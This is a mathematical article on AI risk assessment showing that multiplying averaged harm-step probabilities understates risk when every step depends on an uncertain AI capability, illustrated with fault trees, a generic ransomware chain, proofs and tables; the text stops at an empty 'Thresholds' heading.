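# How Multiplying Average Step Probabilities Understates AI Risk When Capability Is Uncertain

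## A chain of steps to harm and the capability they share

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to estimate the probability of a serious accident that is too rare to estimate by counting past cases. An analyst breaks the accident down into smaller events, estimates the probability of each, and combines the estimates into one probability for the accident. Engineers developed the approach for missiles, spacecraft, nuclear reactors and oil wells. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI systems, where the accident might be a large cyberattack that an AI system carries out or helps someone carry out.

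AI risk estimates often multiply a chain of probabilities. The assessor lists the events that must all happen before the harm occurs, called *harm steps* or simply steps, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. This is correct if the steps are independent. For AI systems they usually aren't, because most of them depend on the same uncertain quantity, the system's *capability*, meaning how able it is at the tasks the harm requires. A system that is good enough for the early steps is probably good enough for the late ones too. Multiplying the average probability of each step ignores this and gives an estimate that is too low, by an amount that can be trivial or a factor of several hundred.

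### Trees, gates and routes

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a harm back to its causes. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) describe the method as deductive in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. The analyst starts with one undesired event, the "top event", and works back through its causes to the "basic events" at the bottom of the tree. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to a 1961 analysis of possible faults in a missile launch control system. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) later explained it in the *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

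Suppose the top event is that an attacker locks up a company's files and demands a ransom. The attacker must complete four harm steps: enter the company's network, gain administrator rights on it, spread to the machines that hold the files, and encrypt the files before anyone steps in. Gates in the tree show how events combine. The four steps meet at an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all of its inputs occur. An OR gate needs just one input. Entry to the network could be the output of an OR gate, since a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw in the company's software would be enough.

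An analyst can read the routes off the finished tree. A *route* is a set of steps that together cause the harm but would not if any one of them were removed. Reliability engineers call it a minimal cut set, although Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest that "minimal failure set" would be more descriptive. The ransom attack has two routes of four steps each. One begins with the stolen password and the other with the software flaw, and the remaining three steps are common to both. Each route is an AND of its steps, and the tree is an OR of its routes. Analysts typically calculate the probability of the harm by adding the probabilities of the routes. Jahanian notes that this can overestimate the total because the sum counts overlapping cases more than once.

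Work on AI uses this vocabulary too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps that links a hazard to a harm. The hazard is often a capability of the AI model, and in those cases the capability that starts the chain also makes the later steps easier or harder.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from an initiating event and branching forward according to whether each system or person succeeds or fails. Nuclear risk analysts combine the two kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The glossary of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines both.

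BSEE (2017), the US regulator of offshore oil and gas safety, works through an event tree in its guide to risk assessment. An initiating event occurs 0.1 times per unit of time. System A then fails (probability 0.02), system B works (0.97), system C fails (0.03), and the crew limits the damage (0.95). Multiplying along the path gives about 0.000055 occurrences per unit of time. BSEE makes each probability conditional on the earlier events in the path. For example, 0.03 is the probability that system C fails *given that* the initiating event has occurred, A has failed and B has worked.

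### When multiplication is legitimate

For any two events A and B, the probability that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

This is the general formula for an AND gate, and it extends to a chain of any length as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. The shorter formula, P(A) × P(B), holds only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning A has happened doesn't change the probability of B.

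BSEE calls two events dependent when their joint probability differs from the product of their individual probabilities. The joint probability of dependent events is often, though not always, higher than that product, and the guide warns that analysts who neglect dependence may underestimate the risk. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) lists the assumption that basic events are independent as a limitation of fault trees, since real events are not always independent.

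The worked example, adapted from the NASA handbook, is a container with several redundant seals. The container leaks if the metal seal, a fused plug and at least two of three compression seals all fail separately, which happens about 3 times in a trillion in the example. It also leaks if a contamination tape fails and a single common cause defeats the seals together, which happens about once in a million. Practically all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so an analyst who left it out of the tree would understate the risk by a factor of several hundred thousand, even with every individual seal probability correct.

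Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to check the routes for this weakness. If a route consists of similar events, such as the failure of several identical valves, one manufacturing defect can cause them all at once. A route in which the same AI system performs every step resembles such a route.

### Probabilities with and without knowledge of capability

An assessor who knew exactly how capable an AI system was would still be unsure whether each step of the ransom attack would succeed, since targets differ and luck plays a part. A step's *probability given capability* is the chance that it succeeds at a known level of capability. Its *response curve* shows how that chance changes with capability.

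In practice the assessor does not know the system's capability level, so they assign a probability to each possible level. These probabilities are the *capability distribution*. The assessor then averages the step's probability given capability across the levels, weighting each level by how likely it is. The result is the step's *marginal probability*. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average a mixture. An expert who is unsure how capable a system is and answers "how likely is it to gain administrator rights?" with one number is giving a marginal probability, knowingly or not.

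Steps are *independent given capability* if, once the assessor knows the level, the success of one step says nothing about another. The textbook page *Conditional Independence* gives the general definition, where C is whatever the assessor knows:

P(A and B given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given C).

Events that are independent for someone who knows a shared underlying factor are generally not independent for someone who doesn't. A probability lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. Someone picks a coin at random, with equal probability, and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are independent for a person who knows which coin it is. A person who doesn't know would start by giving any single toss a 0.5 probability of heads, but after seeing ten heads in a row would be almost certain that the coin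 is the 0.9 one and would put the probability of heads on the eleventh toss at about 0.9.

The lecturer stops there, but the same numbers can be applied to a chain of tosses. Multiplying 0.5 by itself ten times puts the chance of ten heads in a row at about 0.001. The correct answer is the average of 0.9 to the tenth power and 0.1 to the tenth power, about 0.17. Although no toss influences the next, the tosses are dependent for the observer because the coin's fixed but unknown bias affects all of them. An assessor who does not know how capable an AI system is has the same problem, because capability affects every step toward harm.

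### A worked example: two levels of capability and four steps

Suppose the assessor thinks capability is low with probability 0.9 and high with probability 0.1. Each of the four steps in the ransom attack succeeds with probability 0.02 if capability is low and 0.8 if it is high. The steps are independent given capability. These figures are illustrative.

The marginal probability of each step is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098. An assessor who multiplies four of these gets 0.098⁴, or about 0.00009, just under one in ten thousand.

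To find the true probability, the assessor has to multiply within each level first and take the average afterwards:

| | Low capability | High capability | Average over both levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| One given step succeeds | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.098 |
| All four steps succeed | 0.00000016 | 0.41 | 0.041 |

The chain succeeds with probability 0.041, about one in twenty-four. The ratio of this figure to the product of the marginals is the *understatement factor*, R:

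R = (true probability that all steps succeed) ÷ (product of the steps' marginal probabilities).

Here R is 0.041 ÷ 0.000092, or about 440. R would be exactly 1 if the steps were independent, and it is at least 1 if greater capability never makes any step less likely.

Suppose 10,000 AI systems match the assessor's beliefs, so that 9,000 have low capability and 1,000 have high capability. On average, the first step succeeds for 180 of the low-capability systems and 800 of the high-capability ones. The total of 980 matches the marginal probability of 0.098, and the same holds for each of the other steps taken alone. All four steps succeed for about 410 systems, practically all of them high-capability. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities gives an expected count of less than one.

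The general formula for a chain gives the same answer. The attacker's AI system gets into the network with probability 0.098. If it gets in, it has high capability with probability of about 0.82, because a low-capability system would rarely get that far, so the probability of gaining administrator rights given entry is 0.66. A system that gains those rights almost certainly has high capability, so its probability of spreading is 0.80, and its probability of then encrypting the files is also 0.80. Multiplying 0.098 by 0.66, 0.80 and 0.80 gives 0.041. An assessor who multiplies marginals uses 0.098 for all four steps, although the formula uses it only for the first.

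A route can never be more likely than its least likely step, a limit that Jahanian states for minimal cut sets. The probability of completing all four steps therefore cannot exceed 0.098, however the steps depend on one another. The true probability in the example is a bit under half of that limit, while the product of the marginals is about a thousandth of it.

Engineers already handle similar cases by including the shared condition in the tree. In an example from BSEE's guide, a vessel uses two thrusters to hold its position over a well, and each thruster is unavailable with probability 0.0135. The weather is calm with probability 0.9 and high with probability 0.1. In calm weather the vessel loses position only if both thrusters are out, while in high weather the loss of either one is enough. These inputs give a total probability of losing position of about 0.0028, roughly 94% of which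 comes from high weather. Weather changes how many failures the vessel can tolerate, whereas capability changes how likely each step is, but the arithmetic has the same form and the less likely condition again accounts for most of the risk.

Doing the same for AI requires an assessor to specify a capability distribution, which few seem to do. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk typically leave uncertainty implicit in narrative discussion or alternative scenarios instead of using a probability model.

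The example also simplifies in ways that could matter. Steps may be correlated for reasons other than capability. A company with careless staff is easier to break into and easier to move around in, which would raise the true figure further. Dependence between steps can also lower the figure. A noisy break-in might alert the defenders and make every later step harder, which is one reason for BSEE's qualifier "often, but not always". And capability is probably not a single number, since a system that writes convincing emails may be poor at navigating an unfamiliar network. Multiplying produces a smaller error when the skills behind the steps are less correlated.

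Even when the steps share one capability and are independent at each capability level, R is not necessarily large. Suppose low and high capability still have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but each step now succeeds with probability 0.09 at low capability and 0.17 at high. The marginal probability of each step is still 0.098, and the product of four is still about 0.00009. The true probability is now only 0.00014, so R is about 1.5, an error that most assessors could accept. Someone who sees only the four marginal probabilities cannot tell this case from the one in which R is 440.

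## Theory: why multiplying averages gives too low a figure

The two versions of the ransom attack have the same marginal probabilities, but R is 440 in one and 1.5 in the other. They differ in how strongly the steps' success probabilities rise and fall together as capability varies. Statisticians measure this with *covariance*, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if the quantities tend to rise and fall together.

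### Two steps and their covariance

Let C be the AI system's capability, which the assessor does not know, and let p₁(C) and p₂(C) be the response curves of two steps. E[ ] means an average over the capability distribution, so the marginal probabilities are m₁ = E[p₁(C)] and m₂ = E[p₂(C)]. If the steps are independent given capability, both succeed with probability p₁(C) × p₂(C) at any one level. Averaging over the levels gives the true probability:

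P(both succeed) = E[p₁(C) × p₂(C)] = m₁ × m₂ + Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C)).

The second equals sign only rearranges the definition of covariance. An assessor who multiplies the marginal probabilities keeps m₁ × m₂ and drops the covariance. Dividing the true probability by m₁ × m₂ gives the understatement factor for two steps:

R = 1 + Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C)) ÷ (m₁ × m₂).

If two steps of the ransom attack each succeed with probability 0.02 at low capability and 0.8 at high capability, the product of their average probabilities is 0.0096 and their covariance is 0.0548. An assessor who keeps only the product omits a term almost six times as large, and R is 6.7. If the success probabilities are instead 0.09 and 0.17, the covariance is only 0.0006 and R is 1.06. *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (Salako, 2012) derives the same identity for two programs that may fail on the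 same input.

If the two steps have the same response curve, their covariance is the variance of p(C), and R = 1 + (standard deviation / mean)². The same standard deviation therefore gives a larger R when the mean is smaller. A standard deviation of 0.234 gives an R of 6.7 when the mean is 0.098 but only 1.2 when the mean is 0.5.

*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) similarly writes the AND gate as the product of two probabilities plus a term for the correlation between the events. It distinguishes this correlation from dependence between the assessor's uncertainties about the two probabilities. Uncertainty about capability creates the second kind of dependence, because the steps in the ransom attack are independent once capability is known. According to the paper, analysts generally assume the second kind is absent, and this assumption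 strongly affects the results.

With n steps that share one response curve p(C), the true probability is the average of p(C) multiplied by itself n times, so

R = E[pⁿ] ÷ (E[p])ⁿ.

Lenders face the same calculation when they estimate how likely many borrowers are to default at once. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) treats borrowers as defaulting independently once a common risk factor, such as a market index, is known. For borrowers who all have the same default probability p, *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) gives the probability that k chosen borrowers all default as E[pᵏ].

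### Proof that R is at least 1

R is at least 1 if every response curve rises with capability or stays level. Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, proves this for two curves in two lines. Draw two capability levels, X and Y, independently from the assessor's capability distribution. Then

Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C)) = ½ E[(p₁(X) − p₁(Y)) × (p₂(X) − p₂(Y))].

Multiplying out the brackets confirms this. The terms p₁(X)p₂(X) and p₁(Y)p₂(Y) each average to E[p₁p₂], and the two cross terms, which are subtracted, each average to m₁m₂. Half of the total is therefore E[p₁p₂] − m₁m₂, which is the covariance.

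Neither curve falls as capability rises, so if X is the higher of the two levels, both brackets are positive or zero. If Y is higher, both are negative or zero. In either case their product is never negative, so its average can't be negative either. The covariance is therefore at least zero, and R is at least 1.

Zucca (2007), in *An inequality for correlated measurable functions*, extends the proof to any number of steps. Treat the first two steps as one combined step with response curve p₁ × p₂. This curve also rises or stays level, because neither factor is ever negative. Applying the two-step result to the combined step and the third one gives

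E[p₁p₂p₃] ≥ E[p₁p₂] × m₃ ≥ m₁ × m₂ × m₃,

and the argument repeats for as many steps as the chain has. Each additional step multiplies R by a factor of at least 1, so adding a step never makes R smaller.

Zucca also shows that, provided no marginal probability is zero, the product is exactly right (R = 1) only if at least n − 1 of the n response curves are constant across the levels that the assessor considers possible. The assessor can safely multiply if entering the network is the only step that depends on capability, but the product is too low if a second step also depends on it.

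In a cycling time trial, riders race separately against the clock without knowing each other's results. Zucca uses the inequality to show that a rider's chance of beating all of their rivals is at least the product of the chances of beating each one. The rider's own time plays the role of capability, since a fast ride helps against everyone. If ten riders are evenly matched, each has a 0.5 chance of beating any given rival, and multiplying nine of these gives about 0.002. But one of the ten has to win, so each rider's true chance of winning is 0.1, and R is about 51.

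The proof works even if capability is not a single number, as long as any system that is more likely than another to complete one step is at least as likely to complete every other step. The result also holds if capability consists of several independent skills and no step becomes less likely as any skill improves. Jakubowski notes that the one-variable inequality is central to the proof for independent variables. The result can fail if the skills trade off against each other. For example, if developers make a system better at programming at the expense of its ability to persuade people, the probabilities of completing a programming step and a persuasion step could have a negative covariance.

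Researchers who study exams have worked on the same structure, with a student's ability in place of capability and correct answers in place of successful steps, and have worked out which of the assumptions data can test. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) repeats a warning from a 1986 paper by Holland and Rosenbaum that data can never refute the assumption that answers are independent given a hidden ability on its own if that ability may have many levels, because the assumption can then fit any pattern of answers. Adding the assumption that correct answers become more likely as ability rises makes the model testable. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) explains that the assumptions together imply that different answers have a covariance of at least zero. An assessor could therefore record which steps a range of AI systems complete and look for pairs where success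 at one tends to go with failure at the other. A clear case would mean that at least one assumption is wrong.

### When a step gets harder as capability rises

The inequality reverses for two steps if one response curve rises and the other falls, as *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) states in a lemma on functions with opposite orderings. The proof is the same as before, except that the two brackets now have opposite signs.

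A step might get harder for at least two reasons. First, defenders can use AI too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of advances that enable more sophisticated cyberattacks but also improve defensive tools. Second, developers may protect their more capable systems better. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how several AI companies have set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. If an attacker has to get past those safeguards, that step could become less likely while the others become more likely.

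Suppose network entry still succeeds with probability 0.02 at low capability and 0.8 at high capability. Suppose also that encrypting the files before anyone steps in now succeeds with probability 0.5 at low capability and 0.1 at high capability, because defenders have equally capable systems. The marginal probabilities are 0.098 and 0.46, and their product is 0.045. The true probability that both steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.017. R is about 0.38, so multiplying overstates the risk by a factor of 2.7.

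One falling step does not necessarily reverse the error for a whole chain. With the two middle steps of the ransom attack restored, each rising from 0.02 to 0.8, the true probability is 0.0051 and the product of the four marginals is 0.00043, so R is about 12. For the three rising steps alone, R would be 54. The falling step therefore removes much of the error, but the estimate is still more than ten times too low.

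### How large R can get

A chain cannot be more likely than its least likely step. If n steps each have marginal probability m, the chain's true probability is at most m, so R is at most m ÷ mⁿ, or 1 ÷ mⁿ⁻¹.

| Chain | Product of marginals | Highest possible true probability | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 4 steps at 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 steps at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

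How far too low the estimate can be depends more on how unlikely the steps are than on how many there are. If an assessor lists ten steps and gives each a 90% chance of success, the estimate can be too low by at most a factor of 2.6, whatever the capability distribution. With five steps at 10% each, it could be too low by a factor of 10,000.

If the marginals differ, the ceiling on R is 1 divided by the product of all of them except the smallest. For example, a chain with one step at 0.01 and three at 0.9 is unlikely to succeed, but its R is at most 1.4. Almost all of the improbability comes from the first step, so an assessor who has that step right can make only a small further error.

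R reaches the ceiling only if all the other steps are certain to succeed at every capability level where the least likely step has any chance of succeeding. If the steps share one response curve, reaching the ceiling requires each step to be certain to succeed above some capability level and certain to fail below it. The worked example comes fairly close, with an R of 440 and a ceiling of about 1,060. Together, the ceiling and the inequality show that if every response curve rises, the true probability lies between the product of the marginals and the smallest marginal, without assuming a particular capability distribution. For five steps at 0.1, the range is 0.00001 to 0.1, which is too wide to be much use, but for ten steps at 0.9 it is 0.35 to 0.9.

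Miralles-Dolz and colleagues apply limits of this kind to a fault tree for a pressure tank, taken from the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*. If the events are independent, the tank fails with a probability between about 0.00003 and 0.00004. If the analyst makes no assumption about dependence, the upper end rises to 0.00019. In a second version, they also describe the relays' failure rates with probability distributions and ask whether the tank meets a requirement that its failure probability be at most 0.0001. The probability that it meets the requirement is at least 0.97 under independence, but could be anything from 0 to 1 without any assumption about dependence.

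### An approximation for small spreads

When the assessor is only slightly unsure about capability, a short formula gives the size of the error. Let bᵢ be the slope of ln pᵢ, the natural logarithm of step i's success probability, at the average capability level. A slope of 1 means that one more unit of capability multiplies the step's success probability by about 2.7. Then

ln R ≈ Var(C) × (the sum of bᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs of steps).

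For two steps, this follows from treating each curve as a straight line near the average level. The covariance of the two curves is then approximately m₁ × m₂ × b₁ × b₂ × Var(C). Dividing it by m₁ × m₂ gives R − 1 ≈ b₁ × b₂ × Var(C), and ln R ≈ R − 1 when R is close to 1. In a longer chain, every pair of steps adds a similar term.

Four steps make six pairs. If all four slopes are 1 and capability has a standard deviation of 0.16, the variance is 0.0256, so ln R is about 0.15 and R is about 1.17. Multiplying the averages then gives a figure about 14% too low, which is hardly worth correcting when the inputs are rough guesses. But ln R grows with the square of the standard deviation, and it also grows with the number of pairs, which rises from 6 for four steps to 28 for eight.

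The formula also shows how far a falling step can offset rising ones. If three steps have slope 1 and one has slope −1, three pairs contribute +1 and three contribute −1, so the total is zero and multiplying the averages is approximately right. With four rising steps and one falling step, the total is +2 and the product is too low again.

The approximation becomes unreliable when the spread is large or the capability distribution is lopsided. Setting low capability to 0 and high capability to 1 in the ransom attack gives a variance of 0.09. For the version with success probabilities of 0.09 and 0.17, the approximation gives an R of 1.24, while the true value is 1.55. For the version with 0.02 and 0.8, it gives about 1,550 instead of 440. An assessor can use the approximation to check whether the error is negligible, but not to correct a large error.

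### Why the chain rule still works

The general formula for an AND gate also multiplies probabilities, but it is exact because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Anterola and colleagues define the phases of a cyberattack this way and correctly identify the product as the chain rule of probability. The rule holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, because the conditional probabilities already include the dependence.

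Each success is evidence of high capability, so it raises the probability that the next step succeeds. Suppose that five steps have the same success probability p, and that the assessor's beliefs about p follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 4.5. Beta distributions describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. This one has a mean of 0.1, but there is a 50% chance that p is below 0.052 and a 1.5% chance that it is above 0.5. After k successes, the probability that the next step succeeds is (0.5 + k) ÷ (5 + k).

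| Step | Marginal probability | Probability given earlier successes | True probability of getting this far | Product of marginals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.0089 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.0039 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0020 | 0.00001 |

The steps are equally hard, and completing one doesn't make the next easier. The probability of success at each step, given success at all earlier steps, rises from 0.10 at the first to 0.50 at the fifth only because each success is evidence that the system is more capable. The first success raises this probability by the variance of p divided by its mean, 0.015 ÷ 0.1 = 0.15. The true probability of completing all five steps is 195 times the product of their average probabilities.

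When a chain's steps differ in difficulty, the conditional probabilities need not rise from one step to the next, because a later step may be harder. But if every response curve rises with capability, each conditional probability is at least as high as that step's marginal probability.

An expert asked for a conditional probability may give a marginal one instead. Suppose the question is "given that the attacker is inside the network, how likely is it to gain administrator rights?" The wording doesn't specify how the attacker got in, and the expert may picture the same system as before, now placed inside the network, and answer 0.10. This would be correct if someone had handed the system a password, since that reveals nothing about how capable it is. If the system broke in on its own, the answer should be 0.25, because most weak systems would have failed to get in.

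This may be why Anterola and colleagues can call their product exact and also list among their simplifying assumptions that "cross-stage correlation is neglected". The formula accounts for correlation only if the success probabilities put into it do, and Anterola and colleagues describe theirs as priors chosen for illustration.

Multiplying also gives the correct figure if the capability level is fixed first, as in the two-level example. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes its step probabilities conditional on the AI system's benchmark performance, and notes that this helps to capture the dependence between steps. But benchmarks measure capability only partially, so two systems with the same score may still differ in capability, and the remaining uncertainty will push R above 1 again.

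### Average risk and typical risk

R compares averages, so the product of the marginals can be far too low on average and still be too high for the system the assessor is most likely to face. In the ransom attack, the product, 0.00009, is nearly 600 times too high in the 90% of cases where capability is low and more than 4,000 times too low in the other 10%.

The Beta example follows the same pattern. The product, 0.00001, overstates the risk whenever p is below 0.1, which happens about 66% of the time. The median risk is about 0.0000004, or 26 times lower than the product, but the average risk is 195 times higher. Most systems fail, so someone who multiplies marginals and then watches a few systems may well conclude that the estimate was too pessimistic.

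A decision based on expected harm should use the average probability of success, which is 0.041 for the ransom attack. Expected harm weights each possible outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of a very dangerous system contributes 10% of the harm that system would cause. Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for AI misuse should be based on expected harm, which they calculate as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success.

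Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year with the same AI system and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $41 million a year, while the product of the marginals gives about $92,000. The harm in any actual year is unlikely to be close to either figure, because the attackers will almost certainly never succeed if the system has low capability, but will succeed about 410 times and cause $410 million of damage if it has high capability.

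Using the average probability of success can still understate risk if the number of attempts or the harm per success also rises with capability. The inequality Zucca proves applies to any non-negative quantities that rise together, not just to probabilities. If attackers make 1,000 attempts when the system has low capability and 5,000 when it has high capability, the average is 1,400 attempts. Multiplying that by the average probability of 0.041 gives 57 expected successes a year, but the true figure is 205.

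Other decisions depend on whether the risk is above some limit, as with the requirement for the pressure tank, and for these the assessor needs the whole distribution. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, multiplying marginals gives 0.00009 and the system appears to pass, but there is a 10% chance that the risk is about 4,000 times the limit and a 90% chance that it is far below it. Testing the system well enough to establish its capability level would replace the average of 0.041 with either 0.00000016 or 0.41, neither of which matches the product of the marginals.

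## Calculation: how the spread of capability sets the size of the error

An assessor who multiplies five marginal probabilities of 0.1 can be almost exactly right or too low by a factor of up to 10,000. To narrow this range, the assessor has to specify how uncertain they are about capability and how strongly the steps depend on it. The calculations below assume that all steps share one response curve and are independent given capability. The ratio of the true joint probability to the product of the marginals is then R = E[pⁿ] ÷ (E[p])ⁿ, where p is a step's probability given capability and n is the number of steps. Capability affects R only through p, so the size of the error depends on how widely p varies.

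Two things make p vary widely: uncertainty about capability and a steep response curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates one capability number for each AI model from its scores on many tests, uses the curve

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α is the slope. Doubling α changes the score exactly as much as doubling the distance between C and D. An assessor who is very unsure about capability but thinks the curve is shallow can therefore hold the same beliefs about p as one who is fairly sure about capability but thinks the curve is steep, and both will have the same R. The research organisation Epoch AI fits curves of this shape to its own capability scale and notes that a small gain in capability goes a long way where the curve is steep.

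### Ten sets of beliefs with the same average

In every row of the table below, each step has a marginal probability of 0.1. The second column gives the range that the assessor is 90% sure contains p, with a 5% chance that p falls on each side. The other columns give R for chains of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. The figures are illustrative calculations, and the following sections explain each type of distribution.

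| Assessor's beliefs about p | 90% range of p | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.06 to 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Uniform between 0 and 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 93 |
| Bell-shaped capability, s = 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.19 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 810 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 0.02 to 0.23 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 14 | 5,500 |
| Lognormal, error factor 3, capped at 1 | 0.03 to 0.24 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 66 | 1.8 million |
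| Bell-shaped capability, s = 1 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 79 | 490,000 |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 0.0005 to 0.36 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 195 | 1.8 million |
| Bell-shaped capability, s = 2 | 0.001 to 0.47 | 3.6 | 19 | 900 | 32 million |
| Lognormal, error factor 10, capped at 1 | 0.004 to 0.41 | 3.7 | 24 | 1,700 | 140 million |
| Threshold reached with probability 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

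An assessor who multiplies marginal probabilities gets the same estimate in every row. For two steps, that estimate is too low by a factor (R) of 1.1 to 10. R ranges from about 2 to 10,000 for five steps and is at least 20 in every row for ten steps.

The middle rows of the table describe moderate uncertainty. An assessor with Beta(2, 18) beliefs is 90% sure that a step's probability lies between 0.02 and 0.23, which is fairly confident for a judgement about a new AI system. Even so, R is 14 for a five-step chain.

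### Beta distributions

If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, its average is a ÷ (a + b), and the true probability of completing n steps is a product of n fractions:

E[pⁿ] = a/(a+b) × (a+1)/(a+b+1) × … × (a+n−1)/(a+b+n−1).

For Beta(2, 18) and five steps, the probability that all the steps succeed is 2/20 × 3/21 × 4/22 × 5/23 × 6/24, or about 0.00014. Multiplying the five average step probabilities gives 0.00001, so R, the ratio of the two, is about 14.

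Each fraction is the next step's probability given the earlier successes, because k successes turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the corresponding result for failures, using AI models that try a set of problems repeatedly. If success rates across the problems start out as Beta(α, β), the rates on problems still unsolved after n rounds follow Beta(α, β + n), so the remaining problems are harder on average after every round.

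The sum a + b determines how fast the assessor's estimate shifts, and it works roughly like the number of past observations behind that estimate. Beta(10, 90) is similar to having watched 100 comparable steps, of which 10 succeeded. One more success raises the estimate only from 0.100 to 0.109, and R for five steps is 2.2. Beta(0.5, 4.5) is similar to having watched five steps and seen half a success, so one more success raises the estimate from 0.100 to 0.25, and R for five steps is 195.

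R is therefore small only if each estimate of 0.1 rests on evidence equivalent to about a hundred relevant observations. An expert who gives 0.1 for a step that no AI system has yet attempted probably has much less evidence than that.

### Lognormal distributions and error factors

Nuclear risk analysts usually describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. They typically state the spread as an *error factor*. *System Modeling Techniques for PRA* (2009), a set of course slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines this for a lognormal as the 95th percentile divided by the median, which also equals the median divided by the 5th percentile. If the median of p is 0.08 and the error factor is 3, there is a 5% chance that p is above 0.24 and a 5% chance that it is below 0.027.

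Let μ be the average of ln p and σ its standard deviation. The average of pⁿ is exp(nμ + n²σ²/2), and the nth power of the average of p is exp(nμ + nσ²/2). Dividing the first by the second gives

R = exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

The standard deviation σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor, divided by 1.645. For an error factor of 3, σ is 0.67, which gives an R of 1.6 for two steps, 3.8 for three and 87 for five. The formula is the same as the approximation for small spreads, but it is exact here because a lognormal p corresponds to normally distributed capability and a response curve on which ln p rises linearly with capability.

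The lognormal formula for R is exact, but it can give impossible values. For an error factor of 10, σ is 1.4 and the formula gives an R of 7.1 for two steps, 357 for three and about 320 million for five. When each step has an average probability of 0.1, R cannot exceed 100 for three steps or 10,000 for five. The formula exceeds these maximums because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it includes values of p above 1, which no probability can have. With an average of 0.1 and an error factor of 10, about 1% of the distribution lies above 1, but those values dominate the average when p is raised to a high power, since p⁵ is 32 at p = 2.

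With an error factor of 3, less than 0.01% of the distribution lies above 1, but that part accounts for about a third of the R of 87 for five steps.

An analyst can truncate the distribution by setting values of p above 1 to exactly 1, or by discarding them and scaling up the probability of the remaining values. For an error factor of 3 and five steps, the first method reduces R from 87 to 66 and the second reduces it to 58, so the choice makes little difference. For an error factor of 10, after adjusting the median to keep the average at 0.1, R is about 1,700 with the first method and about 750 with the second.

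The gap between the two methods widens as the chain gets longer. Moving the excess weight to 1 implies that the assessor sees a 1.1% chance that every step is certain to succeed, and for ten steps that 1.1% accounts for more than four-fifths of the true probability. An assessor who chose an error factor of 10 probably didn't mean that, so a distribution limited to values between 0 and 1 is a better choice for likely steps.

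The problem rarely matters in reactor analysis because the probabilities are much smaller. The example in the NRC slides is a pump that fails to start once in 1,000 demands. With an error factor of 10 around that average, less than one part in 100 million of the distribution lies above 1. Harm steps with probabilities of 0.1 or 0.5 are much closer to 1.

Only uncertainty that the steps share increases R. The NRC slides state that the average of X × Y equals the average of X times the average of Y if the two quantities are independent. An assessor whose uncertainties about the steps are independent can therefore safely multiply the averages, however large the error factors. If half of the variance of ln p comes from a shared source and half is specific to each step, the exponent in the formula for R is halved. For an error factor of 3 and five steps, this reduces R from 87 to about 9.

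Estimates of AI capability contain both kinds of uncertainty. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits one capability number per AI model to scores on many benchmarks, and the scores scatter around the fitted curves with a standard deviation of 0.449 on a log-odds scale. The paper treats this scatter as separate for each score. If harm steps behaved the same way, the scatter would not raise R, but uncertainty about the capability number itself would.

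### Thresholds

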